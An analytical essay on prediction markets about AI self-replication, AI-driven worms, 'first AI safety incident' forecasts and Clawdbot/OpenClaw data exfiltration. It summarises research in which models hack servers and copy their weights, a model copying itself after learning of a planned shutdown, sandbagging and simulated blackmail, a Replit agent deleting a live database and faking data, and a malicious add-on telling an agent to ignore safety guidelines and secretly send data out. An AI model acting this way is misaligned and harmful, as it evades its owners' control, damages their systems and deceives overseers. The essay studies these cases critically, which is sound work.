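Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, by the user AlexMizrahi, required a chain of three computers, X₁, X₂ and X₃. The AI on X₁ had to install AI software on X₂ against the will of X₂'s owner, and the AI on X₂ had to do the same to X₃. X₁ could belong to the attacker, so the chain needed only two break-ins, and one person could own both X₂ and X₃. The AI also had to write code and run commands to spread, which excluded an ordinary virus with a fixed method. Nobody had to observe the whole chain if there was "overwhelming evidence" that it existed.

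The market's creator, AlexMizrahi, narrowed it considerably in two comments. When the trader jonsimon asked whether a proof of concept at somewhere like the hacker conference Defcon would count, AlexMizrahi replied that the AI had to spread without the consent of the hardware's owners, which should rule out lab demonstrations. AlexMizrahi held YES shares at the time, so this answer went against the creator's own bet.

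Another trader, tailcalled, asked about simple programs that query an AI elsewhere and follow its directions. Those wouldn't count either, because the AI itself had to run on several independent machines, which makes it harder to shut down. AlexMizrahi added that a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) owned by an AI is practically impossible to distinguish from one that a person runs with an AI's help.

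The Manifold market settled NO on January 6, 2025, with 108 traders and no known objections. Its price had stayed surprisingly high, and was 12% on December 15, 2024, with 105 traders. That same month, the community prediction was 0.5%, with 41 forecasters, on Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses autonomously self-replicating LLMs*, which had the same deadline.

The wording may explain part of this gap, since a small worm would have satisfied AlexMizrahi but would not be a "major" attack. It hardly explains a 24-fold difference with about two weeks left and no known outbreak. A trader who bought NO at that price could make about 14% in three weeks. Traders who passed up that profit were probably not paying attention or were worried about a surprising ruling.

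### Fifty devices and ten other owners

Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, question number 31330, sets a much higher bar. It resolves YES if, according to credible sources, an AI system based on an LLM or other foundation model (a large general-purpose model) replicates itself onto 50 or more devices before January 1, 2030. The question had no forecasts in a copy from January 2025, and no later community prediction is known. The known prices come from a mirror market on Manifold, *AI Warning Signs*, by the user Haiku, who copied the criteria and promised to resolve it the same way.

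Under the first of the four clauses in the fine print, the replication must not rely on continued human control. It still counts if a victim clicks on a malicious link or the AI sends stolen data back to whoever released it, but not if the AI needs a deliberate signal from a human operator to keep spreading after its release. Under the second, accidental and intentional releases both count. The question is therefore not strictly about AI going rogue, since a criminal's worm that does exactly what the criminal wanted would settle it YES.

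The third clause requires evidence that at least one copy was "live" and made a further copy. A single machine that sends its weights to 50 others, where they never run, doesn't meet the clause. AlexMizrahi's chain has the same requirement, because the AI on X₂ has to infect X₃.

Under the fourth clause, at least 10 of the infected devices must belong to "a different individual or corporation", and the example makes clear that this means different from whoever owns the rest. In total, at least 50 devices must be infected, and at least 10 of them must belong to owners other than the one with the most.

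| Infected devices (n) | Most under one owner (m) | Devices elsewhere (n − m) | Enough for YES? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 9 | No |
| 51 | 41 | 10 | Yes |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| 49 | 1 | 48 | No |
| 10,000 | 9,991 | 9 | No |

The top two rows are the example from the fine print, in which one more infection outside the company changes the answer. The last row is the oddest, because a worm that overran a large company would not count if it reached only nine machines elsewhere, even though it would be a far bigger event than the one in the second row. The clause is meant to enforce the words "open internet" in the title, and spread across owners is a reasonable proxy for that.

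The resolution criteria for Metaculus question 31330 don't mention whether the machines' owners consent. If a university with 40 machines and a partner with 10 agreed to let a worm spread between them, the experiment would meet both of the question's numerical thresholds. It would not count in AlexMizrahi's market, because the owners were willing. Someone who predicted NO on 31330 would have to rely on Metaculus administrators giving some weight to the title, which describes replication "like a computer virus".

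The first clause could also be hard to apply. Investigators who find an AI worm may see traffic to a server that a person controls, which the fine print allows, but be unable to tell whether the server sent back instructions to continue. This is AlexMizrahi's botnet problem again. The clause makes a sensible distinction, but the evidence needed to apply it may exist only on the attacker's computer.

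The Manifold mirror was at 82% with 17 traders on January 31, 2025, and still at 82% with 18 traders in a copy of the page from April. There is no known later probability. The only known comment links to other questions in the same series and invites suggestions. A copy of the page from September 2025 has the same criteria, with no added clarification.

An 82% chance over the four years and eleven months to the deadline is equivalent to a constant 29% chance per year. If no qualifying event has happened by early December 2026, the same yearly rate would give a 66% chance of one between then and the deadline. That is only a baseline, because the evidence about what models can do has changed a great deal since early 2025.

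### The Fudan experiments and the question of capability

Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024), question 28134, can resolve without an actual outbreak of self-copying AI. It opened on September 12, 2024, and a copy of the page from February 2025 shows two forecasters with a median date of November 5, 2026. By October 2025, it had three forecasters, an estimate of May 13, 2026, and no comments. With so few forecasters, one new forecast could easily move the date by six months.

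*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), an obvious candidate for the answer, had already been published. It tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, connected each model to software that let it run commands and prompted it to plan several steps ahead. They told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, working copy of both the model and this software.

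Qwen copied itself in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten, and neither refused. In some of the failures, Llama started a dummy server and passed it off as the copy's model. In another, a system shut down the server running its own model because of a suspected conflict between programs. One success is enough to show that a model can copy itself, though ten trials give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds.

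The instruction specified the local device, so the published rates are for copying within one computer. The team had first copied a system between two machines on a local network, then moved to a single isolated server for safety. In another scenario, they told a system to replicate and to pass the same instruction to its copy, which it did. That resembles the live copy in the third clause of question 31330, but the researchers asked for every step and owned all the hardware.

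None of this comes close to settling the two questions that depend on the number of computers. The experiment used no computer without its owner's consent, and it involved no break-in and at most one new device. The paper appeared in the last month of AlexMizrahi's market, but it gave traders no reason to expect a YES because the market's creator had already excluded lab demonstrations.

It is much stronger evidence for 28134, although the question's title leaves two things open. The first is how hard the task has to be. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a forum analysis, says the Fudan system copied its weights and adapted to errors, but concludes that it didn't meet the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation set by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

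It is also unclear which date to use. A model has an ability from the moment it exists, whether or not anybody tests it. If the Fudan result counts and the release date is used, the answer is July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, which was before the question opened. If the demonstration date is used, the answer is December 2024. The two people forecasting in February 2025 evidently expected the question to require something harder, since their median was almost two years after the Fudan paper. There is no known ruling.

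The same team later reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) that 11 of 32 systems could replicate, including one with a model of only 14 billion parameters. In one scenario, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself, although nobody had told it to. The working definition covers copying to a device the system can already access, so it leaves out breaking into a device, the ability a real worm would need most.

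### A worm on a closed network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that also breaks into the machines it copies itself to. The University of Toronto and several partners built it around a freely downloadable LLM small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU). The worm scans the network, picks a machine, works out a way in, tries to gain administrator rights and then installs a copy of itself. If one approach fails, the LLM devises another, whereas an older worm has only the exploits its author gave it.

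The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. With no human help, it gained administrator access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached seven generations of copies. It also read public security advisories and used them to break into machines through flaws published after the model's training ended.

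The conditions favoured the worm. The team had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and none ran antivirus or similar defences. Individual break-in attempts still succeeded only 44% of the time, though other copies could try again later. The team also wrote tools for installing copies, because the model kept making errors when it tried to do this unaided. The result shows that a model with purpose-built software around it can spread through a vulnerable network, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

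The worm easily meets several of question 31330's conditions. It ran without human control, the question allows intentional release, and some copies made further copies, which shows they were live. But no single run could reach the required 50 copies, because the network had only 33 machines. That shortfall is partly due to the experiment's size, since at the same success rate a network of 81 machines would yield 50 copies. A trader might also count the copies from all the runs together, about 306, because the criteria don't say that all 50 must come from one outbreak.

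The researchers owned every machine, so the number of devices elsewhere was zero no matter how they were added up. If AlexMizrahi's market had still been open, it would have excluded the worm for much the same reason. The worm formed chains far longer than three, but none of the machines' owners was unwilling.

News of such a result can sound like news of an outbreak. Clark (2026) announced in a heading in *Import AI 467* that self-replicating AI viruses "are here", but called the worm a prototype in the text below. Scientific American reported that the worm wouldn't infect any computers because it had stayed in an isolated virtual environment. A judge who relied on "credible sources" would have to read past the headline. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, the researchers didn't trust its records and checked the machines independently. In a real outbreak, nobody would have that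 access to every infected machine.

An experiment from a month earlier ran outside the laboratory network and exposes the gap in 31330's rules on ownership. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research rented four servers in Canada, the US, Finland and India for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave one prompt to a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on the first server. The model broke into the second server, installed its own weights and instructions there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third server, and a further copy took over the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

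Three new copies are far fewer than 50. But suppose somebody repeats the test with 40 servers rented from one cloud company and 10 from another. A literal reader could answer YES, because the devices belong to two corporations and the copies travelled over the open internet. NO is the better reading, because a customer who rents servers to attack them has harmed nobody, but as in the university example, that reading depends on the title.

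The requirement for a live copy would hardly be an obstacle in such a test. In separate runs with a larger Qwen model, only 6% of attempts to hack a third machine and install a working copy there succeeded. But if 50 copies each made one independent attempt at that rate, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%.

As of May 2026, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of no case of self-copying in the wild with locally run language models. Hugging Face was breached two months later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the breach as a multi-day hack by OpenAI agents. The breach raises the separate question of whether the agents copied themselves.

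Household devices may be the easiest way for one of these questions to resolve YES. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimated on October 12 that small models may be only months away from replicating on smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. In their tests at Anthropic, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models could already complete the whole process in a simplified test.

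Such a worm would meet the ownership rule almost automatically, because nearly every oven or TV box it infected would belong to a different household. Zhou and Freeman expect it to spread slowly, taking days to double. If it doubled every three days from a single device, it would pass 50 new devices in about 17 days. The hard part would be noticing the worm and proving that nobody was steering it.

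### What counts as a copy

An AI agent consists of a model, whose weights can take up a terabyte, software that lets the model use tools, and text files that hold the agent's instructions and memory. People who disagree about whether an agent has copied "itself" often disagree about which of these parts it had to copy.

Palisade's chain moved all of them, and each copy could run without the machine it came from. The Toronto worm is a less clear case because copies on machines without a GPU send their reasoning tasks to copies that have one. An infected thermostat, for example, would hold the worm's code but not its model. To save hardware, the team also ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs in the main experiments, so the 20.4 copies per run included no new installations of the model. In a separate test, Guan and colleagues had the worm install everything, including the model, and it succeeded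 in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Under AlexMizrahi's rule that the AI itself must run on each machine, only copies that include the model would qualify.

Palisade also tested Claude and GPT. Outsiders can't copy those models' weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse. This showed that it could break in and set up a working AI, but that AI was a different model. If one of those copies later installed Qwen on another machine, Qwen would be replicating itself, even though Claude never had.

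*Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, argues that copying without weights deserves separate attention. An agent that runs on OpenClaw, the open-source agent software, gets its personality from about 50 kilobytes of text. It can put those files on a rented server, install OpenClaw there and keep using the same company's model. In the post's example, a user asks her agent to copy itself to a cloud provider, and by morning two agents are running with the same personality and aims. The files are about 20 million times smaller than a terabyte of weights, so the author expects this kind of copying to happen first. The author also considers it less dangerous than stealing a model's weights, and closer to the familiar problem of computer viruses.

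The main argument for requiring an AI to copy its weights concerns shutdown. Pan and colleagues left hosted models out of their experiments because a copy that relies on OpenAI's servers stops working, along with the original, when OpenAI switches those servers off. AlexMizrahi gave a similar reason. On a related Manifold question, *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?*, the trader alexlyzhov pointed out that if a virus queries a language model in the cloud, "the virus replicates but the LM does not". The creator took this to be about someone stealing a model's weights, said that wouldn't qualify, and offered to clarify the text. There is no known reply to alexlyzhov's actual point.

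The argument that a company could shut these agents down is weaker than it looks because, as the forum post notes, an agent can switch to another company's model or to one that anyone can download. It would lose only the weights and keep the memory and goals in its text files, so the text files seem to be what is really being copied. Still, a company could stop many such agents at once if they all used its model, which it couldn't do to 50 machines that each held their own weights.

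The words "AI model" in the title of question 28134 suggest that the weights themselves must be copied. Question 31330 supports a broader reading because it asks about an AI system "based" on a model, and a system can spread while the model stays where it is. A NO trader could cite the third clause, which mentions an instance "copying its weights". But that phrase is part of an example about dormant copies, not a definition, so the broader reading is somewhat stronger.

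The choice of reading could change the price a lot. If a trader sees a 50% chance that a worm carrying its own weights will meet every other condition by 2030, and a further 30% chance that only agents using hosted models will do so, the fair price is 50% on the narrow reading and 80% on the broad one. Nobody is known to have asked Metaculus or Haiku which reading applies.

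## A columnist's forecast of the first AI safety incident, and a stricter rival

Rob Toews, a partner at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, predicted that 2025 would bring the first real AI safety incident. One of his two examples was a model secretly copying itself to another server. Every December, Toews publishes ten predictions about AI in his Forbes column and grades his previous ten. The Manifold user HenriThunberg opened markets on the 2025 predictions and promised to settle them according to his grades. ProjectVictory distrusted that arrangement and responded with the market on 2025 safety incidents, whose strict standard would have ruled out Palisade's shutdown tests.

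### What Toews predicted

Toews's other example was sandbagging, in which a model hides its full ability in tests, in this case to avoid closer scrutiny. In the excerpts published in Radical Ventures' *10 AI predictions for 2025*, he wrote that the incident would most likely harm nobody and that somebody would detect and neutralise it before it did real damage.

The longer text reproduced in Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* limits AI safety to the risk that systems behave in misaligned ways outside human control, and excludes problems such as surveillance and bias. It doesn't define "incident". Toews cited Apollo's experiments, published that month, but still wrote that no safety incident had ever occurred in the real world, or at least none that anyone had publicly reported. Evidently he didn't count behaviour that researchers provoke in a test, so Claude Opus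 4's simulated blackmail would not have counted either.

He was less consistent about whose goals the AI had to pursue. His general description covers a system that deceives people "in pursuit of its own goals". But in his sandbagging example, the model hides its abilities to advance "whatever goals it has been given". An agent that lies to its user to finish the user's task fits the example but not the description.

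### A market bound to a columnist

HenriThunberg promised to follow Toews's verdict "even if I or others disagree with his decision", and added that this left the creator free to bet. On most Manifold markets, a creator who trades has a conflict of interest, as AlexMizrahi did when ruling on malware while holding YES shares. Here traders knew that Toews would decide instead of the creator, and roughly when.

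The arrangement had drawbacks. HenriThunberg couldn't clarify anything, because only Toews knew what Toews would accept. Moderators couldn't help much either, since even a poor verdict from Toews would be the correct settlement under the market's terms. Anyone who read the column first, including the market's creator, could buy at the old price before other traders reacted.

Radical's excerpts give the ninth prediction as a forecast that the payments company Klarna had overstated its use of AI, while the market and Toews's later review give one about robotaxis. The reason is unknown. The difference didn't affect the tenth prediction, but it shows why a market creator who defers to an outside source should also copy the exact text, as HenriThunberg did.

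The larger worry was that Toews was grading his own forecasts. ProjectVictory commented that many of the previous verdicts had been questionable, and offered to bet the market down to 20% if it had stricter criteria and didn't rely on the columnist's own assessment. The Manifold market stood at 48% with 14 traders on April 28, 2025. If the true chance of an incident was 20% and Toews was sure to recognise one, 48% was the right probability only if he had a 35% chance of declaring an incident in a year without one, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48.

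Another user replied that a Tesla driving itself into a truck was arguably an AI safety incident, but that "it already happened." On that broad reading, the first incident came before 2025. Toews's description is narrower and would exclude the crash, because a car that fails to detect a truck has malfunctioned without pursuing any goal of its own.

### Toews's record as a judge

Toews (2023), in *How Accurate Were Our 2023 AI Predictions?*, marked eight of ten predictions correct. Toews (2024), in *How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?*, marked six of ten correct, for an average of 70% over the two years. A trader who used only that record would have given the safety prediction a 70% chance, but the market already put it lower.

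Traders had complained about Toews before. In Manifold's *3) The terms “large language model” and “LLM” will become less common*, a market on one of his 2024 predictions, one trader wrote that he had marked a bunch of incorrect predictions as correct. Another pulled out because Toews graded his own work, and a third was sure he would grade this one in his own favour. Toews marked the prediction as incorrect, and a reply in the thread reads "I stand corrected".

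None of these traders named the verdicts they objected to. One possible example is Toews's 2023 prediction that developers would start running out of text to train language models. He marked it correct on the grounds that they were now "much closer" to running out, which is a weaker claim. Another is his 2024 prediction that an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models, would see meaningful adoption. He marked it correct but conceded that the transformer remained dominant "by far".

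The transformer verdict is easier to defend than it sounds, because Toews had said from the start that transformers would not go away. Manifold's *6) An alternative to the transformer architecture will see meaningful adoption* stood at 83% with 59 traders in an undated snapshot from before the verdict, so the market favored the answer Toews later gave. One trader thought that Mamba, a rival design, had already crossed the threshold, and another asked how much adoption would be enough.

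His 2025 review produced a sharper dispute. Manifold's *3. Donald Trump and Elon Musk will have a messy falling-out* also required the quarrel to have meaningful consequences for AI, and it resolved YES on December 15, 2025, with 68 traders. Toews admitted that judging the consequences took "some speculation", since nobody could know what would have happened otherwise, but he thought it safe to assume they were meaningful. One trader called this pure speculation and, with an expletive, called the outcome "a joke". MachiNi had warned earlier that the prediction was unfalsifiable. Another user, apparently HenriThunberg, replied that the setup had pros and cons but added, "At least it's clean cut for resolution."

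Toews had much less room for interpretation on robotaxis. Manifold's *9. Robotaxi services will win double-digit market share in ride-hailing* required that share in at least five major US cities. The market stood at 17% with 30 traders in a copy from September 2025. Toews listed Waymo's share in five cities, found double digits in only three, and marked himself wrong. A trader had already worked out which five cities Waymo would need, which nobody could have done for a criterion as vague as "meaningful consequences".

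### The verdict on the safety prediction

The safety prediction had no number to check, but Toews (2025), in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, marked it "Wrong", along with four others. The closest case he considered was a cyberattack reported by Anthropic, in which a group backed by the Chinese state got around Claude's safeguards and had it hack into organisations autonomously. He excluded this because the hackers had set the goals and directed the main steps, so Claude was doing what its users wanted. He had not yet seen an AI "truly going rogue", by which he meant forming its own goals and acting on them in explicit conflict with its users' intentions.

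This is stricter than his prediction. The model in his original sandbagging example could have been serving a goal that somebody gave it, but his review required the AI to form its own goal. The change made it harder for him to be right, the opposite of what the traders had feared. In the version of the review published as Forbes' *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (2025), Toews told readers about the online market betting on him and invited them to look at it. There is no sign that the market influenced his grades.

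A trader holding YES could have cited an incident that Toews didn't discuss. In July 2025, outside any staged test, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business network SaaStr. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent ignored explicit instructions not to alter code and fabricated data to cover up the error.

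It is closer to the prediction than the Claude attack is, but I think "Wrong" was still the better grade. Covering up a mistake doesn't show that the agent had a goal that conflicted with Lemkin's, and an agent can delete a database through incompetence. The argument for YES is stronger under Toews's original wording, because an agent might fake data to make it look as if it had completed its task.

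The timing of Toews's review also favoured NO. It was published by December 15, so it couldn't cover anything that happened in the last two weeks of the year. Evidence of an incident can take much longer than two weeks to become public, as it did with ROME's cryptocurrency mining.

Given the verdict, HenriThunberg's clause required a NO resolution. The last known price was 40% on October 30, 2025, with 18 traders. There is no known record of the settlement or of any dispute over it. The markets on Toews's 2026 predictions have the same clause. When somebody asked for the resolution criteria in Manifold's *4. Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable*, the answer was "his personal judgment."

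### ProjectVictory's alternative

ProjectVictory split the subject into 13 options, most of which had nothing to do with rogue AI, such as fatal crashes of self-driving cars, security failures in AI-written code and deaths caused by medical systems. According to Manifold's copy of the criteria, $100,000 in damage could make an incident serious, but damaged test equipment didn't count towards that total. A cybersecurity incident had to reveal sensitive data, give access to protected systems or delete important data from a live system. A flaw found and fixed before it did damage didn't count.

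The two options on misaligned agents combined these definitions with ProjectVictory's demand for unambiguous proof of malice and intention. Another option covered serious incidents of persuasion or blackmail in which an AI was heavily involved, whether it acted alone or under a criminal's direction.

These criteria are much clearer than Toews's, but they leave out most of what he predicted. He expected an incident that somebody would stop before it hurt anyone. A model caught sandbagging would not count under any option, because it would have caused no damage and exposed no data. Self-copying could count as a cybersecurity incident if the copied weights qualified as sensitive data, which the criteria don't specify, but somebody would still have to prove malice. Toews's forecast for 2025 could therefore have come true while both misalignment options resolved NO.

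### "Directly and unambiguously"

WilliamGunn objected to this standard, writing, "No way this is going to resolve yes for anything." ProjectVictory answered that the standard for misaligned agents was strict on purpose, so that a YES would mostly require something new, and asked Gunn to suggest better wording. ProjectVictory thought only self-driving crashes, among the listed events, had happened in earlier years.

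Gunn replied that traders needed to know whether the question required evidence that would satisfy most people or a sworn statement from an investigator that the AI was directly responsible and that nothing would have happened without it. Besides the "Will I believe that..." wording and the OECD's database, he suggested using AIAAIC's public repository of AI incidents and controversies, where traders could examine past cases. As an example, he gave the case of the man who used ChatGPT to plan the Cybertruck explosion outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, which AIAAIC had already listed. He wanted ProjectVictory to explain the reasoning if that case didn't count as a misuse of AI that led to a death.

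ProjectVictory accepted part of this, agreeing that the bombing was an AI safety incident. It didn't fit any existing option, so ProjectVictory added one for another deadly crime planned with a language model. The new option excluded the Las Vegas case because adding an option that would resolve YES at once was pointless. ProjectVictory also explained that official confirmation of AI's direct involvement would be enough, for example that an AI had written the faulty code or that a car had crashed itself while on autopilot. Nobody would have to prove that the incident couldn't have happened without AI.

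That answers Gunn on most of the options but not on the two that matter most here. An official can confirm from records that an AI wrote some code or was steering a car. Malice and intention are much harder to confirm, and ProjectVictory didn't say what evidence would be enough.

Gunn's wording, "Will I believe that...", would not have improved the evidence either, but traders would have known from it that they were forecasting a person's opinion, as they already did in HenriThunberg's market with Toews. ProjectVictory would still have had the advantages, as a judge, of having no published prediction to defend and being willing to answer questions while the market was open.

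The Replit case, a good test of the database proposal, matches ProjectVictory's definition of a cybersecurity incident almost word for word, because the agent deleted data in production. But the OECD's entry describes the data loss as permanent, while the AI Incident Database records that the agent delayed recovery by wrongly claiming a rollback was impossible, which suggests Lemkin got at least some of the data back. The difference could affect whether the damage passed $100,000, and neither description establishes malice. A database would have helped ProjectVictory find the case and confirm that an AI was involved, but NO would still have been the safer ruling on both misalignment options.

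ProjectVictory is not known to have ruled on the Replit case or on any of the 13 options. The only recorded settlement is an N/A for a duplicate entry.

### The prices in April and May 2025

The market had 20 traders on April 18, 2025, according to Manifold, and 27 on May 24.

| Option | April 18 | May 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident, misaligned agent | 38% | 47% |
| Cybersecurity incident, misaligned agent | 40% | 46% |
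| Serious incident, persuasion or blackmail | 37% | 38% |
| Another deadly crime planned with a language model | 66% | 66% |
| Cybersecurity incident, AI-written code | 68% | 64% |
| Internal investigation over police use of AI | 67% | 63% |
| Deadly incident, manufacturing equipment | 41% | 36% |
| Deadly self-driving crash, driver present | 83% | 77% |
| Deadly self-driving crash, no driver | 60% | 54% |
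| Prompt injection in production | 76% | 70% |
| Deadly incident, military equipment | 62% | 56% |
| Cybersecurity incident, AI running in production | 45% | 35% |
| Deadly incident, medical system | 43% | 33% |

Nine of the 13 prices fell, as expected after five weeks without a qualifying event. At a constant rate of risk, the two misalignment options would have dropped to about 34% and 36%, but they rose by nine and six points. Anthropic's publication of Claude Opus 4's blackmail results two days before the May snapshot might explain the rise, although the blackmail option itself moved by only one point. With so few traders, one or two bets could also have caused the rise.

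Both prices look too high for such a strict standard. ProjectVictory had thought 20% was reasonable for an AI safety incident under stricter criteria, and in May each of these options was at more than twice that. The prices are also hard to reconcile with the market on Toews's verdict. An incident that met either misalignment option would almost certainly have satisfied Toews too, so his market should have been no lower than the chance that either option resolved YES. On April 18 that chance was about 63% (1 − 0.62 × 0.60) if the two options were independent, but Toews's market was at 48% ten days later. The prices were consistent only if traders expected the two options to resolve YES mostly together, over the same incident.

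On May 24, a NO share on the serious-incident option cost Ṁ0.53, so anyone who agreed with Gunn that such proof never comes could have expected a profit of 89% by the end of the year. Either few traders agreed with him, or traders expected ProjectVictory to accept less proof than the criteria required.

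## The market on a Clawdbot agent leaving its host in February 2026

Clawdbot is a personal AI assistant that people install on their own computers and direct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands, read and change files, and remember earlier conversations. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it was released in November 2025 and is designed to act on its own initiative. Its developer, the Austrian engineer Peter Steinberger, renamed it twice. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it became Moltbot on January 27, 2026, after Anthropic raised a trademark concern, and OpenClaw on January 30. When announcing the final name, OpenClaw reported 2 million visitors in a single week.

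At about that time, the Manifold user PierreS opened *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated*, a market on whether one of these agents would exfiltrate "without help from its human to another host" by the end of February. It stood at 67% with 45 traders on February 23.

### A verb without an object

The title doesn't specify what the clawdbot exfiltrates. The natural reading is that it exfiltrates itself, which fits the phrase "to another host", since a host is the computer a program runs on. That would take little time or computing power. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, an OpenClaw agent's text files would upload in about a second, and some free hosting services would be good enough to run the copy.

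The resolution criteria, however, are about data. They require credible research or official documentation showing that a Clawdbot instance sent data to a remote host without "direct human instruction or approval" at the time, though a human may have set the agent up beforehand. Proofs of concept count if they show successful autonomous exfiltration, whereas cash and AlexMizrahi had both excluded staged demonstrations from their markets.

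The market's criteria cover a much more common event than its title does, which is the kind of mismatch that Metaculus's checklist warns against. An agent that moved itself without being told to would satisfy both, because its own files are data, but one that sent a stranger a single password would satisfy only the criteria.

A note under the description attributes it to AI, which makes it harder to work out what PierreS meant. The detailed examples in cash's market were good evidence of cash's intentions, but the details here may only be an AI's guess at what PierreS intended, and PierreS may have written only the title. Still, PierreS published the description and had it in place on February 23, and traders had nothing else to go by.

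Nobody seems to have checked the market's description closely. It lists Anthropic alongside the Clawdbot project as a source of official security advisories, although Anthropic did not make the software. It also reuses sentences from a blog post by Chang, Narajala and Habler, researchers at the networking company Cisco, and changes their meaning. When the researchers wrote that "the tool facilitated active data exfiltration", they meant one malicious add-on. The description uses "the tool" to mean Clawdbot itself and changes the single add-on to plural "skills".

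As a result, the description presents the event it asks about as having already happened. ProjectVictory had thought it pointless to add an option that would resolve YES at once. By the same logic, a NO trader could argue that PierreS must have meant something harder to achieve than what security firms had already reported, but it is just as likely that PierreS didn't notice the problem.

### What the security reports proved

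*How the Clawdbot/Moltbot AI Assistant Becomes a Backdoor for System Takeover* (Vikkii and Somalkar, 2026), published on January 29, describes how researchers at the security company Straiker got a test assistant to hand over stored credentials in reply to a WhatsApp message. This proof of concept is older than the market, whose description uses the name OpenClaw and so dates from January 30 at the earliest. The description also repeats Straiker's sentence about the test almost word for word. The market's criteria do not require the evidence to be new.

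In this demonstration a person asked for the files, and the criteria exclude "direct human instruction", which on a plain reading covers an attacker's instruction as well as the owner's. The title excludes only help from "its human", meaning the owner. The title is therefore more lenient than the criteria about who may give the order, though it is stricter about what has to leave the computer.

This difference matters because OpenClaw agents often obey the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, distinguishes an agent's owner, who controls its setup, from non-owners, who can only talk to it. For two weeks in February, twenty researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents in a laboratory environment and found that the agents complied with non-owners and disclosed sensitive information. The setup departed from OpenClaw's security advice, which is to keep untrusted people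 away from an agent's chat channels. Still, if an agent leaks data to a non-owner who asks for it, the answer depends on whether one applies the title's "its human" or the criteria's "human".

Cisco's test fits the criteria better. Chang and colleagues ran OpenClaw with an add-on called "What Would Elon Do?", which contained instructions for the agent to ignore its safety guidelines and send data, silently and without asking first, to a server controlled by the add-on's author. Nobody had to order the transfer when it happened. One commenter argued that the user had installed the add-on but had neither intended nor directed the exfiltration. The criteria allow a human to do the setup.

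One objection is that the add-on's author chose the data and the destination, and the agent only delivered the data. Diana Kelley of Noma Security made comments that support both sides in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. She called malicious add-ons a familiar supply-chain problem, which suggests ordinary malware, but she thought the threat was greater here because "an AI-driven operator" carries out the actions with the user's permissions.

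The criteria define "autonomously" as meaning through the bot's own actions, not through "manual user commands or intentional data transfers". The add-on's author certainly intended the transfer, but "intentional data transfers" comes right after "manual user commands", so it probably refers to transfers the user intended. On that reading, Cisco's test qualifies, even though the agent was following someone's instructions.

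Several comments relied instead on a vulnerability, CVE-2026-25253, and its severity score of 8.8 out of 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail*, the US government's entry on the flaw, older versions of the software would connect to an address they received in a link and send it an access token without the user's approval. Techzine explains that an attacker could use this to take over the system once somebody clicked a malicious link. A very literal reader might count it, since data did leave without approval. But ordinary program code sent the token, and the same flaw could exist in software with no AI. The criteria accept vulnerability reports as sources, but a report still has to show that the bot acted autonomously, which a severity score doesn't measure.

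The rest of the evidence in the thread was weaker. One comment listed Trend Micro and Palo Alto Networks among the firms that had confirmed the exfiltration route. Trend Micro's analysis evaluates risks, including data theft, and *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) also warns that data could leak, but neither demonstrates that it did. Another comment cited a Noma Security demonstration called "CLAW Splinter" that supposedly extracted credentials across 135,000 exposed installations. There is no known report by that name.

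Counts of installations varied widely. Vikkii and Somalkar found about 4,500 exposed installations, the market's description gives 42,665, and a trader had seen a figure of 150,000 within hours of the market's opening. None of these figures shows how many installations sent anything out.

### Whose decision was it?

CalibratedGhosts, an account run by three AI agents, held YES but called the standard of proof high and wrote that autonomous intent is hard to tell apart from an operator's direction. The criteria cover only what the bot did and whether a human told it to, not its intent. Intent would matter more if the market were resolved by its title, since an agent that leaves without its human's help presumably has some reason to leave.

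Suppose somebody had found a copy of an OpenClaw agent on a rented server. The logs might show the agent renting the server and copying its files there, but they would look much the same if the owner had asked for a copy, as the user does in the example from *Personality Self-Replicators*. An embarrassed owner could deny having asked. The agent's instructions might not settle whether the owner asked either, because an OpenClaw agent can edit its own instruction files, as Shapira and colleagues point out. Another Manifold market addresses part of this problem by excluding cases in which a human clearly uses the AI as a tool for deliberate hacking or theft.

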